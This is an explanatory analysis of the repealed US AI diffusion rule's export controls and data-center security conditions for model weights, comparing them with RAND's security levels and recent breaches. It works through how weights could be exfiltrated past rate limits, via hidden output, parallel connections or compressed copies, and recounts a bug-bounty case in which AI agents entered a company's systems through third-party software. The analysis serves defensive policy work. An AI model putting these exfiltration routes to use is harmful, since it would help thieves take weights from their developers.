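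For models, the time limit could be an advantage. Officials would have to review their criteria every year, which is about how often the 10^26 line needed it, and every developer could read the same definition. But BIS would still have to base that definition on operations, test results or names, and it would have the weaknesses of whichever BIS chose. Publishing it would also show developers exactly where to stop. A company whose model fell just inside the definition might keep the weights at home for a year to see whether the control expired.

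## What security did a foreign data center need in order to hold the weights?

A foreign data center that held controlled weights had to meet roughly the US government's standard for cloud services that handle its most sensitive unclassified data. Its operator also had to limit how fast data could leave the machines and check the backgrounds of the people who worked on them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the security requirements in Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of its regulations, which has 19 numbered paragraphs. It wrote them for validated end users, the data center companies it approved in advance to receive controlled chips. Paragraph 8 let these companies store weights outside the listed countries only in a facility that a company from a listed country owned or operated. The facility also had to comply with paragraphs 14, 15 and 18.

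Those three paragraphs are also the three sets of standards in License Exception AIA, so they bound companies that had never applied for approved status. BIS did not reword them for the exception, so they refer throughout to "the VEU" (the validated end user), and any other holder of weights would have had to read that term as meaning itself.

Until the January 2026 deadline for meeting these standards, a developer could apparently have put its weights in a foreign data center that had not yet installed any of the required protections.

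### Paragraph 14: the building and its computers

Paragraph 14 relies on *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalog of security measures, or controls, that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains for federal agencies. FedRAMP, the program that clears commercial cloud services for government use, selects controls from the catalog according to how much harm a breach would do. Its strictest selection, FedRAMP High, is for unclassified systems whose failure could be catastrophic, such as those of police and emergency services. BIS required data centers to match FedRAMP High and named nine controls to go with it.

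| Control | What the operator had to do |
|---|---|
| AC-3(7) | Grant access by job role, so that staff can open only what their work requires |
| AT-2(1) | Include practical exercises, such as fake phishing emails, in security training |
| CA-8(3) | Have testers try to get past the building's physical protections |
| CM-7(4) | Keep a list of forbidden programs and block them |
| CM-11(2) | Let only users with special privileges install software |
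| IR-4(14) | Run a security operations center to detect and respond to incidents |
| PE-3(3) | Post guards at chosen entrances around the clock |
| PM-3 | Budget for security |
| PS-7 | Set security rules for contractors' staff and check that they follow them |

Some of these added real protection. myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5*, a list of the controls, lists basic access enforcement in NIST's Low, Moderate and High selections but role-based access in none of them, so an operator could have met the High selection without role-based access. The list of forbidden programs added less, because the High selection already requires operators to run only approved software.

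Operators also had to treat the weights as high-impact data under FIPS 199, the federal standard for grading information by the harm that would result if outsiders read it, altered it or cut off access to it. BIS rated the weights High on all three and gave the same rating to the private techniques that developers use in advanced training. That makes sense, because a rival with enough chips might gain as much from the techniques as from one finished model.

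The availability grade fits weights less well, because the developer could send another copy if a foreign data center lost its own. High availability also usually means keeping backups at a second site, and each backup is another complete copy of the weights that someone could steal.

Each year an outside assessor had to attest that the data center met the controls, and the operator had to make the result available to BIS. The assessor needed FedRAMP accreditation and had to have already certified a cloud company at the High level. BIS did not require the data center itself to have a FedRAMP authorization, which would have been hard to get for a site in Abu Dhabi without federal customers.

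The rest of paragraph 14 mainly covers physical attack. Server rooms could not have windows, and the building had to comply with three sections of a Defense Department standard for rooms that hold classified intelligence. The operator could choose between round-the-clock guard patrols and perimeter sensors with a 15-minute response, but the nine-item list above required guards at entrances either way. The operator also needed hardware and software to detect and defeat tampering, such as a technician altering a server to copy the data passing through it.

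BIS also required procedures to "address and prevent seizure of chips". It did not say who might seize them, but the host government or its police are the most likely. A private company can do little to keep them out of the building. It could perhaps set the machines to lock or erase themselves before a seizure, which would also protect the weights, though BIS mentioned only chips.

### Paragraph 15: dedicated machines and slow exits

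Paragraph 15 contains the measures specific to AI. Operators had to follow every best practice in *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, a National Security Agency information sheet, and take the actions recommended for the goals it cites from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Both documents were voluntary advice until BIS made them binding, and BIS did not explain how an assessor should decide whether a company had complied. Operators also had to log and monitor use of the model, including fine-tuning and use through other companies' interfaces.

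The weights had to be stored on devices that no other organization used or kept data on. Cloud companies usually put several customers on one machine to save money, and an attacker who rents space on that machine can look for flaws that expose the other customers' files.

BIS required the weights to be "stored" on dedicated devices. Taken literally, this causes trouble for any working service. A server that answers questions holds the weights in memory alongside documents its customers have just sent, which are other organizations' data. Since BIS wrote "stored," it probably meant the disks that keep the weights permanently.

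The remaining measures rely on the weights being a very large file, since a thief needs time to send out a terabyte. For every interface through which someone could reach the weights, directly or indirectly, the operator had to work out the rate at which information needed to leave for the interface to do its job. It then had to monitor the outgoing flow and make it impossible to exceed that rate.

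If an interface was fast enough to transfer the weights out within six months, BIS also required the operator to limit access to a narrow, well-defined API (application programming interface, a fixed set of requests that a program accepts), such as one for asking the model questions or fine-tuning it. The preamble doesn't explain why BIS chose six months.

### Working the six-month test

The cutoff rate is the size of the weights file divided by the number of seconds in six months, about 15.8 million. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, makes a file of one terabyte, or 10^12 bytes, so its cutoff is about 63 kilobytes a second. Text takes up about four bytes per token (the word or part of a word that a language model produces at each step), so this is roughly 16,000 tokens a second. A one-gigabit network link carries 125 megabytes a second and would move the whole file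 in a little over two hours.

| Size of weights file | Cutoff rate | Cutoff in text tokens | Time over a one-gigabit link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 gigabytes | 16 kilobytes a second | 4,000 a second | 33 minutes |
| 1 terabyte | 63 kilobytes a second | 16,000 a second | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 2 terabytes | 127 kilobytes a second | 32,000 a second | 4 hours 27 minutes |
| 10 terabytes | 634 kilobytes a second | 160,000 a second | 22 hours 13 minutes |

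A popular chatbot easily exceeds the cutoff. At 50 tokens a second per user, about 320 simultaneous conversations are enough for the one-terabyte model. An image service reaches the same cutoff, 63 kilobytes a second, by sending a one-megabyte image every 16 seconds. Nearly every commercial service would have needed the narrow API, but most already had something close to it, because their customers send a prompt, get an answer, and have no command for downloading a file.

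BIS set the rate limit at whatever legitimate use required, so busy services did not have to slow down. If a service produced a million tokens a second, an intruder who controlled the software that sends them could replace every answer with pieces of the weights file and extract a terabyte in about three days, though customers would notice at once. Hiding the pieces in 1 percent of the output would take about 290 days. The security of a large service therefore depended much more on the quality of its API review than on the rate limit.

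The review also had to cover protecting the API against "model extraction attacks", a term BIS did not define. The term can mean calculating some of a model's weights from its answers, but security researchers often also use it for distillation. Under the broader meaning, a developer serving customers from Abu Dhabi would have had to guard against distillation, though the rule imposed no such duty if it served the same customers from Virginia.

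The test would have changed more for administrators. They usually manage servers through a remote login that lets them run any command and copy any file, often over a link of a gigabit a second or more. An operator could have kept this login but limited its speed. Typing commands and reading the results takes perhaps 10 kilobytes a second, and at that speed copying out a terabyte would take more than three years. But administrators sometimes have to send out large files, such as the contents of a server's memory after a crash, which may include the weights. For faster connections, the operator would have had to replace the general login with a short list of permitted actions, such as restarting a server or reporting its temperature.

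Connections inside the data center also seem to count as interfaces. A storage machine that delivers a terabyte to a new server in ten minutes sends data at about 26,000 times the cutoff rate. At the cutoff rate, the transfer would take about six months, which BIS can't have intended. The operator would presumably have needed a narrow API for this too, perhaps one that released the file only in encrypted form and only to approved machines. BIS gave question-answering and fine-tuning as examples of a narrow API, and the words "such as" leave room for others.

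The rule doesn't specify which version of the weights an operator should measure. A thief would probably accept a compressed copy that worked slightly worse but was a quarter of the size. Measuring that copy lowers the cutoff for a one-terabyte model from 63 to 16 kilobytes a second. A careful operator would have used the smallest version that worked well.

BIS also applied the test to each interface separately. An operator with ten connections, each running at 50 kilobytes a second, would have passed on all of them, even though together they could transfer a terabyte out in about 23 days. Each connection would still have had its own speed limit, but none would have needed the narrow API.

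### Paragraph 18: the staff

Paragraph 18 covers the people with access, because rate limits don't stop an employee from walking out with a disk. The operator had to draw up a plan for vetting everyone who could enter the data center or use its systems. BIS gave specific criteria only for people allowed into the building without an escort. The operator could decide how strictly to vet an administrator who worked only remotely.

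The operator had to check unescorted staff against the Treasury Department's sanctions lists and review their employment history. Anyone who had worked for a government, military or intelligence service in a country of concern "should be excluded from consideration", as should anyone who had worked for an organization on the US sanctions or export blacklists. People who had worked for ordinary companies based in those countries needed extra vetting for continuing ties or obligations that might lead them to act for such a company.

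These criteria concerned past employers, not nationality. A Chinese citizen who had worked only for American companies could pass, but a French engineer who had once worked for a Chinese ministry could not. The rule also didn't distinguish between kinds of government work. The arms-embargoed countries included Lebanon and Iraq, so an electrician in Abu Dhabi who had once worked for the Lebanese government would have failed just like a former Chinese intelligence officer.

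The operator also had to run a program for detecting and managing insider threats, following a guide from CISA. These programs look for warning signs among people who have already passed vetting, such as starting to open files unrelated to their jobs.

### What only approved chip buyers had to do

Most of the other paragraphs in Supplement No. 10 applied to validated end users but not to every company that held weights. The most important was paragraph 13, on foreign ownership, control or influence. It used the factors that the US government applies to contractors who handle classified information, and added others, such as the company's financial health, any record of unauthorized technology transfers, and counterintelligence concerns about its owners and senior managers. A validated end user had to show that nobody in a country of concern had such ownership, control or influence over it.

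Under paragraph 3, approved buyers also had to stop depending on advanced chips and certain networking equipment from companies based in countries of concern. They had to report joint ventures with such companies and any stakes that investors from those countries held in the buyers, except for very small holdings of publicly traded shares. Other paragraphs banned ties to those countries' militaries and required buyers to report regularly on chips, cooperate with BIS audits, and keep records for five years.

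None of this applied to a company that held weights under License Exception AIA without being an approved chip buyer. A company headquartered in Japan could have qualified with a large Chinese minority shareholder and Chinese network equipment, as long as its data center met paragraphs 14, 15 and 18. FedRAMP High includes supply-chain controls, but they don't exclude suppliers by country. Paragraph 18 opens by referring to the personnel requirements in paragraph 13, which the Japanese company would not have had to meet.

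Large cloud companies would mostly have needed approved status anyway to build big data centers outside the listed countries, but smaller sites would not have needed it. Under a separate exception for small orders, a company could import chips with up to 26.9 million units of total processing performance a year, equal to about 1,700 Nvidia H100s. One copy of a one-terabyte model fits in the memory of 13 H100s, so an American developer could have served customers from a modest data center in Brazil without undergoing the ownership review.

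This may have been deliberate. BIS had already limited the exception to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a listed country, and it may have thought that was enough to keep hostile owners out. But a company that meets this requirement can still have hostile minority shareholders or lenders, and paragraph 13 covers that kind of influence.

### The October 2024 program

BIS had started approving foreign data centers as trusted buyers three months before the diffusion rule. It set up the program in a rule published in the Federal Register (2024) on October 2, 2024, which extended an older program for companies in China and India. Samsung and SK hynix already used the older program to supply their chip factories in China. The new one covered data centers in any country where advanced chips required a license, except arms-embargoed countries. BIS expected the rule to bring only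 ten applications.

The October rule had no provisions on model weights and set no fixed security standard. Each applicant had to describe its own arrangements, including guards, staff access, network design, logging, and plans for handling incidents. Applicants also had to explain how much computing power their various uses required and list their current and potential customers. The preamble called for compliance with "relevant NIST standards", but the regulation itself called only for a "cybersecurity plan".

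A committee of officials then judged the application. According to a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department chairs the committee, which also includes the State, Defense and Energy departments. The committee considered the applicant's record on export controls, its relationships with foreign companies and its willingness to accept on-site inspections. The applicant's government also had to assure the United States that the technology would be safe. If the committee approved, BIS sent a letter with conditions tailored to the risks. Every six months the company had to report its chip inventory and how it and its customers were using their computing power.

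In January 2025, BIS made many of these topics fixed requirements in Supplement No. 10. For companies from the listed countries, it promised not to add other conditions when approving them and aimed to decide complete applications within 30 days. Companies from elsewhere could still face extra requirements depending on the location, as well as talks between their government and the US government. BIS also shortened the half-yearly reports by dropping the questions about how the company and its customers used the computing power.

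A fixed list of requirements was the only practical way to cover weights under a license exception, because a developer using the exception never applied to BIS. No committee read its security plan and no letter set conditions, so the developer had to be able to look up the requirements itself. The disadvantage was that BIS could not require more at a particular site. If officials learned that a foreign intelligence service was recruiting staff at one data center, they could tighten that company's conditions under the October program, but Supplement No. 10 set the same terms for every facility that relied on the exception.

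## Would those conditions have stopped a state attacker?

The security conditions would probably have stopped most criminals and made routine spying harder, but a leading intelligence service that made the weights a priority could probably still have stolen them. The usual scale for judging this comes from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which grades protection by the strongest attacker it is likely to withstand.

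### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff from leading AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. The experts judged how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. RAND then assigned each protective measure to the lowest level at which the attack it counters becomes realistic.

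| Level | Attackers it should usually withstand | Independent layers of defense |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | None specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | None specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and disloyal employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence services, which can run more than 100 a year | 4 |
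| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | 8 |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. Stopping a state attacker could require SL4 or SL5, depending on how badly the state wants the weights. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable, and that off-the-shelf products could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

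### The conditions against the scale

RAND's report predates the diffusion rule. The table below uses RAND's levels, and its last column is an inference from comparing RAND's lists with Supplement No. 10.

| Measure | Where RAND lists it | What Supplement No. 10 required |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP High | SL4 | The same, with a yearly outside assessment |
| Guarded data center | SL3 | The same; SL4 adds heavier guarding and a ban on devices near the weights |
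| Tests of physical security | SL3 | The same |
| Protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence | SL5 | Three sections of the building standard for such rooms |
| Dedicated devices for the weights | SL3 | The same |
| Access only through a restricted interface | SL3 | Only for interfaces fast enough to release the weights within six months |
| Limits on output rate | SL4, enforced by hardware | Limits on every interface, with no hardware requirement |
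| Insider-threat program | SL3 | The same; SL4 adds occasional integrity tests of employees |
| Vetting of investors | SL4 | Only for approved chip buyers |
| Approval by several people for sensitive access | SL3 | Not mentioned |
| Encryption of the weights while the model runs | SL4 | Not mentioned |
| Independent layers of defense | SL3 and above | A "defense-in-depth" plan, with no number of layers |

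Together, the conditions roughly meet SL3, with several measures from SL4 and a few SL3 gaps. FedRAMP High looks like the strongest match, but it is only one of about 40 measures RAND lists for SL4. The National Security Agency's advice, which BIS made binding, also includes isolating stored weights and protecting them in hardware where feasible, so a strict assessor might have demanded more than Supplement No. 10 spells out.

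BIS let operators choose how to enforce the limits on output rate, so they could have used software. At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at critical points, because an intruder who takes over a machine may be able to change its settings. Some of the experts considered rate limits an excellent safeguard that would hardly affect legitimate use, while others thought they would not work and would badly damage the service.

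The most important measure the conditions omit is confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted until they are inside a protected part of the processor, so that even the people running the server cannot read them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step. In mid-2024 RAND considered it feasible in the near term but not ready for commercial use, which may explain why BIS did not require it about half a year later. BIS could still have set a later deadline for it, as it did for the security conditions as a whole.

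BIS also did not limit how many people could have access to the weights. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of authorized people is cut to a few dozen at most. Others thought this was unnecessary or impractical. Under paragraph 18, an operator could have given hundreds of people access as long as it vetted them all.

The experts disagreed about how much protection SL3 measures give, so a grade of SL3 does not settle whether the conditions would have worked. At the extremes, some believed these measures were enough against every attacker, and others believed that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. The experts' opinions differed much less about weaker attackers.

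Attackers only need to succeed once, so a defense that usually works can also fail if they try often enough. Suppose each serious attempt has a 5 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is then about 40 percent. Each additional data center that holds a copy gives attackers another place to try.

### The stolen key at Microsoft

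The 2023 breach of Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service, shows that a state can break into a company that meets federal security requirements. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and industry experts, found in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that hackers linked to China read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organizations. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department issued the diffusion rule a year and a half later.

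The hackers had obtained a signing key, which a cloud company uses to confirm that a user has logged in. Microsoft created the key in 2016 and had planned to retire it in 2021, but it had stopped replacing such keys manually after a large outage and had not automated the process. Microsoft had meant the key only for personal accounts, but a flaw in its systems made the key work for business and government accounts too. The hackers had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

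The State Department's security team, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion, using a log available only to customers who bought a premium service. When the Board finished its review, Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had stolen the key.

FedRAMP clears services at several levels, so the breach is imperfect evidence about FedRAMP High. But the Cyber Safety Review Board found that the federal security requirements underlying every level did not consistently demand sound handling of keys and login credentials, and it asked NIST to update its catalog of controls. BIS published its nine additions to FedRAMP High about ten months later, and none of them dealt with signing keys.

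The Board also concluded that the breach was preventable. Other large cloud companies already replaced their keys automatically, kept records of every login credential they issued, or limited each key to a single customer. A company could therefore meet the same federal requirements with good or bad key management, so an AI developer choosing a foreign data center would have needed to check more than its certification.

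Paragraph 15 would have helped against an intruder with a stolen key. Model weights are much larger than emails, and on an interface running at the six-month cutoff rate, an intruder with six weeks of access could have copied less than a quarter of the weights. On a faster interface, preventing the theft would have depended on the narrow API. If the stolen key also gave the intruder administrator powers, and the rate limits were only software settings, the intruder might have raised the limits. RAND's requirement for hardware limits addresses this problem.

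Soon after the Exchange Online breach, a group that the US government has linked to Russian foreign intelligence also broke into Microsoft. It read senior staff's email and later reached some of the company's source code. Public cases like these probably understate what states can do. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state operations they knew of had never become public.

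### Cathedral and Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026, Cathedral, a startup with far fewer resources than a state, used AI agents to get into Anthropic's internal systems but did not reach its model weights. The agents got in through third-party software in less than half a day (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). Cathedral, which sells AI security tools to companies and the US government, was working under Anthropic's bug bounty program, which rewards outsiders for finding security flaws.

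An Anthropic spokesperson said Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), which draws on Washington Post reporting. Cathedral's agents then got in through commercial tools that Anthropic used for administration and sales. They reached meeting records, salaries, job offers and internal chats about advanced models. According to Anthropic, they did not reach customers' conversations with its models, the code of its AI systems or the weights. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day.

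Cathedral called this a wake-up call for American companies, since flaws in ordinary office software were enough to endanger the most advanced organizations. Anthropic said Cathedral had exaggerated the national security implications and had not fully followed the program's rules. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report at the Post's invitation and thought the problem was serious. He said the risk from outside software is common and hard to manage, but that Anthropic could have done better.

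The case is some evidence that a developer can protect its weights from an intruder who is already in its office systems. It is weak evidence about states, because Cathedral had limited time and said it had kept its access to data to a minimum. A foreign intelligence service could have stayed for months and used the chats and personnel records to decide which employees to approach. The diffusion rule would not have closed this route, because paragraph 14 applied to data centers and covered a developer's sales and personnel software only if that software was connected to them.

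The speed of the intrusion also matters for RAND's scale, because its feasibility scores describe what attackers could do in 2024, and RAND warned that the scores might change substantially. If a startup's agents can find a way into a leading AI company in half a day, some criminal groups may already be capable of operations that RAND expected only from stronger attackers. A data center that met the same conditions would then be less secure than when BIS wrote them.

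### When the host government is the attacker

When weights are stored in a foreign data center, the host country's government could also steal them. RAND's estimates mostly assume that a foreign state has to steal the weights secretly from a distance. RAND warned that developers would find it much harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil.

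A host government can send police into the building with a court order. It can require the local telephone company to intercept traffic, or make the data center's operating license depend on cooperation. It can also pressure local staff, sometimes through their families or residence permits. None of this requires breaking into a computer, and local law may permit some of it.

BIS designed the conditions mainly to keep weights away from countries of concern, and they did little to protect the weights from the host country. Because the United Arab Emirates is not a country of concern, the staff rules did not bar a former Emirati intelligence officer from working unescorted in an Abu Dhabi data center. The ownership review for approved chip buyers had the same gap.

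BIS did require an agreement between governments in one situation. A company headquartered outside the listed countries could be approved to buy chips for a particular country only if its government had an arrangement with the United States, and BIS could revoke the approval if either side ended it. But an American developer that stored weights in the same country under License Exception AIA needed no such arrangement.

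Rate limits would not protect the weights if the police seized the disks. Encrypting the disks would help as long as the operator kept the keys out of the host's reach, perhaps in the United States. A running server is more exposed, because someone with physical control of it can try to read the decrypted weights from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this, so its absence from Supplement No. 10 matters more in Abu Dhabi than in Virginia. Even with confidential computing, the host would have the hardware and time to attack it, and RAND lists such attacks as a separate way of stealing weights.

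Political incentives offer some protection. A government that openly seized American weights would risk losing access to American chips, and cloud companies would hesitate to build there again. If it copied the weights secretly, it would face these consequences only if someone found out.

### The case for a floor

BIS's best defense is that it set a minimum. The rule left developers free to use confidential computing, admit fewer people or refuse to store weights in a country they did not trust. Developers also had commercial reasons to be careful, because a thief could sell access to their most valuable product or use it to catch up with them. Unlike voluntary promises, the minimum was also enforceable, because an accredited outside assessor had to check the main security controls every year.

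The required security may also have been higher than what many developers had at home. The diffusion rule set no security standard for weights that stayed in the United States. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. The speaker noted that the companies had not stated their levels publicly. If the estimate was right, a developer that met BIS's conditions in Abu Dhabi would have protected its weights better there than in California, at least against outside hackers.

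Since every copy of the weights is complete, an attacker can go after the least protected one. Making a foreign site much more secure than the developer's would have done little to stop a state that could attack either, so the conditions only had to keep the foreign copy from becoming the easiest target. They probably did that against remote attackers, but not against a hostile host government, which has power over the foreign site that it lacks over a building in California.

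RAND's advice also supports a modest start. RAND recommended that organizations get the measures for one level working well before spending heavily on the next, because costs rise steeply and some of the most demanding changes could take years. BIS gave companies one year. If it had required full SL4 protection by January 2026, many companies might have failed to comply or complied only on paper.

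A security minimum still has to rise as models become more dangerous. Several developers have published policies that require stronger security as their models gain more dangerous abilities, and RAND intended its security levels to help them do this. BIS's conditions were the same for every model above the threshold, however capable it was. They also referred to a specific version of CISA's goals, so BIS would have had to amend the rule to adopt a newer one.

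BIS could not simply have required SL5, because nobody could meet it. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, by multipliercg, reports that the SL5 Task Force has been building prototypes and trying to turn SL5 into a standard AI companies could adopt, while laboratories' own security teams try to improve protection without slowing development. Requiring SL5 abroad would in practice have banned foreign hosting until that work was finished, and the copies in California would still have had whatever protection their developers chose.

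## Why was the rule withdrawn, and what went with it?

The Trump administration said the diffusion rule would stifle American innovation and damage relations with other countries. Both complaints mostly concerned the rule's worldwide limits on chips. The controls on weights had drawn less criticism, but the administration dropped them at the same time, and BIS has not added a new entry for weights to the control list.

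### Eighteen months of non-enforcement

The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, a week before the change of administration, but exporters had until May 15 to comply, according to a client alert on JD Supra (2025). Once in effect, the rule was part of the EAR, so BIS could stop enforcing it with an announcement but needed another rule to delete it.

On May 13, 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Commerce Department announced that it had begun to rescind the rule. According to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, had told enforcement officials not to enforce it. BIS planned to publish a formal notice and, later, a replacement. In January, the law firm ArentFox Schiff had predicted that a new administration full of "China hawks" would not reverse course on AI export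 controls any time soon.

Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists three documents that BIS issued the same day: a policy statement on chips used to train AI models, advice on preventing the diversion of chips, and guidance on advanced Chinese chips. BIS offered no equivalent advice on storing weights abroad.

The formal repeal took another 18 months. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes BIS as unusually quiet for most of that time, with many staff leaving and a long government shutdown. BIS planned to finish the repeal by the end of September 2026 and missed that date by seven weeks. On August 26, 2026, the security conditions for data centers still appeared in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, a reprint of the regulations.

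Until the repeal, companies relied on BIS's promise not to enforce the rule. The promise was easy to interpret for weights because no earlier control applied to them. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* points out that the rule contained the first export controls on weights.

Withdrawing the rule was harder for chips, because it had rewritten existing controls. Since November 2023, BIS had required a license to send advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, even if the company was in another country. On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance that this requirement had applied all along, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Chinese firms might have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licenses during an 18-month gap in enforcement. Trump administration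 officials disputed that there had been a gap.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) finally repealed the diffusion rule in a regulation that took effect on November 19, 2026, and was written mainly to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips in other countries. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the regulation the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. The BIS press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the regulation and directed BIS to issue it. The regulation's summary treats the repeal as a formality that completes the May 2025 announcement.

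### What is left for weights

The repeal removed every provision that controlled weights. Morrison Foerster reported that BIS deleted "most" of the diffusion rule, and the parts it kept concern chips. The most detailed list of deletions is in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter that strongly favors the repeal.

| Provision | What it did | Status since November 19, 2026 |
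|---|---|---|
| ECCN 4E091 | Put the weights of very large closed models on the control list | Gone |
| License requirement in § 742.6 | Required a license to send those weights to any country | Gone |
| § 734.9(l) | Extended US law to weights trained abroad on controlled chips | Gone |
| License Exception AIA, § 740.27 | Let companies from listed countries hold weights without a license | Gone, with the list of countries |
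| Red flag 28 | Warned cloud companies about customers who train very large models | Gone |
| Data center approvals in § 748.15 | Let approved buyers import chips if they met security conditions | Gone |
| Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 | Set the security conditions | Binds no one, because the provisions that applied it are gone |
| § 734.9(h) | Extends US law to advanced chips made abroad with US technology | Still in force worldwide |
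| License Exception ACM | Lets manufacturers move chips and related items for production | Still in force |

Without License Exception AIA and the data center approvals, nobody has to meet the security conditions in Supplement No. 10, even if its text remains published. Operators can still use the conditions as a checklist. The National Security Agency's advice on deploying AI, which Supplement No. 10 had made compulsory, is voluntary again.

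The repeal may also have ended the October 2024 program for approving foreign data centers, which BIS had placed in § 748.15 too. Gayed reports that BIS deleted the whole data center framework from that section, which would include the older program. Ending the program would make little difference to weights, which it did not cover.

Several of the January 2025 rule's distinctions therefore no longer apply. An Emirati company that wants its own copy of an American model no longer faces a presumption of denial because of where it is based. A French laboratory no longer needs US government permission to license its weights to a Brazilian bank just because it trained them on American chips. Laboratories in the United States no longer need the special exemption for foreign employees because the license requirement it lifted is gone. The general restrictions on embargoed countries, blacklisted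 buyers and dangerous uses remain, and BIS can still write to an individual company to require it to get a license.

### The complaints were mostly about chips

The chip limits affected far more buyers than the weight controls did. Outside the listed countries and the countries of concern, BIS would have presumed approval of chip licenses until a country's total between 2025 and 2027 reached 790 million units of total processing performance, or about 50,000 Nvidia H100s. Above that total, it would have presumed denial.

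Every country got the same quota. ArentFox Schiff complained that giving India and the Solomon Islands identical amounts would be a compliance nightmare for everyone, including BIS. Sellers would have had to check how much of a country's quota remained and attach purchase orders or similar contracts to their applications so that BIS could count the chips. BIS also limited how much of their computing power American cloud companies could place outside the listed countries.

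The diplomatic complaint arose because a government could be friendly to the United States and still find its companies under a quota that did not apply to their competitors in Germany or Japan. Morrison Foerster wrote that BIS abandoned the rule amid protests from both industry and US partners. Gayed writes that the rule also pushed allied governments to negotiate with suppliers of non-American hardware. Any such talks took place before any quota applied, so they would be evidence of how governments expected the rule to work rather than of its effects.

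Objections to the weight controls were more technical. To show that its closed model was exempt, a developer had to compare it with the best open model, and ArentFox Schiff expected this to cause companies trouble, possibly severe trouble. The firm worried more about the red flag for cloud companies, which could have extended export law to AI training services sold in the United States to foreign companies' U.S. subsidiaries, depending on how the new administration read it. Gayed objected in principle to regulators trying to police numbers stored on servers all over the world.

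None of these complaints was about guards, rate limits or staff vetting. The chip quotas might have restricted foreign hosting more than the weight controls did. An American developer that met the security conditions could send its weights to Brazil without a license, but without approved status it could import only enough chips for a modest data center there.

BIS could have dropped the quotas and kept the weight controls, because the weight controls had their own provisions. The November 2026 rule kept a license exception and the worldwide scope of the chip direct product rule, so the administration was willing to save parts of the January 2025 rule that it found useful, but it did not keep the security conditions for weights.

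### The case for the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security defended the rule in the rule's preamble as a way to spread advanced AI gradually, and it accordingly set quotas for approved companies that rose over time. A company from outside the listed countries could apply to be an approved buyer in a particular country. Its limit there was 633 million units of processing performance at the start of 2025, rising to about 5.1 billion, equivalent to 320,000 H100s, by 2027.

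BIS could have used access to chips to improve security. From the second quarter of 2025, the allowance for one approved company exceeded the quota that all unapproved buyers in its country had to share for three years. A company that wanted a large data center therefore had to accept the conditions in Supplement No. 10, including the restrictions on who could store weights. BIS had little other power over foreign data centers, but foreign companies badly wanted American chips.

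The third argument is that one published rule is better than a series of private deals. Under Supplement No. 10, companies could read the conditions before they applied, and governments could see what their companies would have to do. If officials negotiate each deal separately, a country may get better terms because it offers investment or has influence in Washington, even if its data centers are no safer. Uniform terms also make it harder for a host country to demand weaker security by pointing to a concession another country got.

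### What happened without it

Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* listed possible replacements after the May 2025 announcement, including a stricter worldwide system without tiers, an end to the exception for small chip orders, controls aimed at smuggling centers such as those in Southeast Asia, and direct negotiations between governments. The administration's main replacement resembled the controls on smuggling centers. In November 2026, the administration required licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies that file reports.

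The administration's approach partly supports the critics, since it judged that it could address diversion without rationing chips to more than a hundred countries. But it still sorts countries by risk and treats companies according to where they are based, as the diffusion rule did. The approach also weakens the diplomatic argument for repeal, because the Bureau of Industry and Security now warns that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system.

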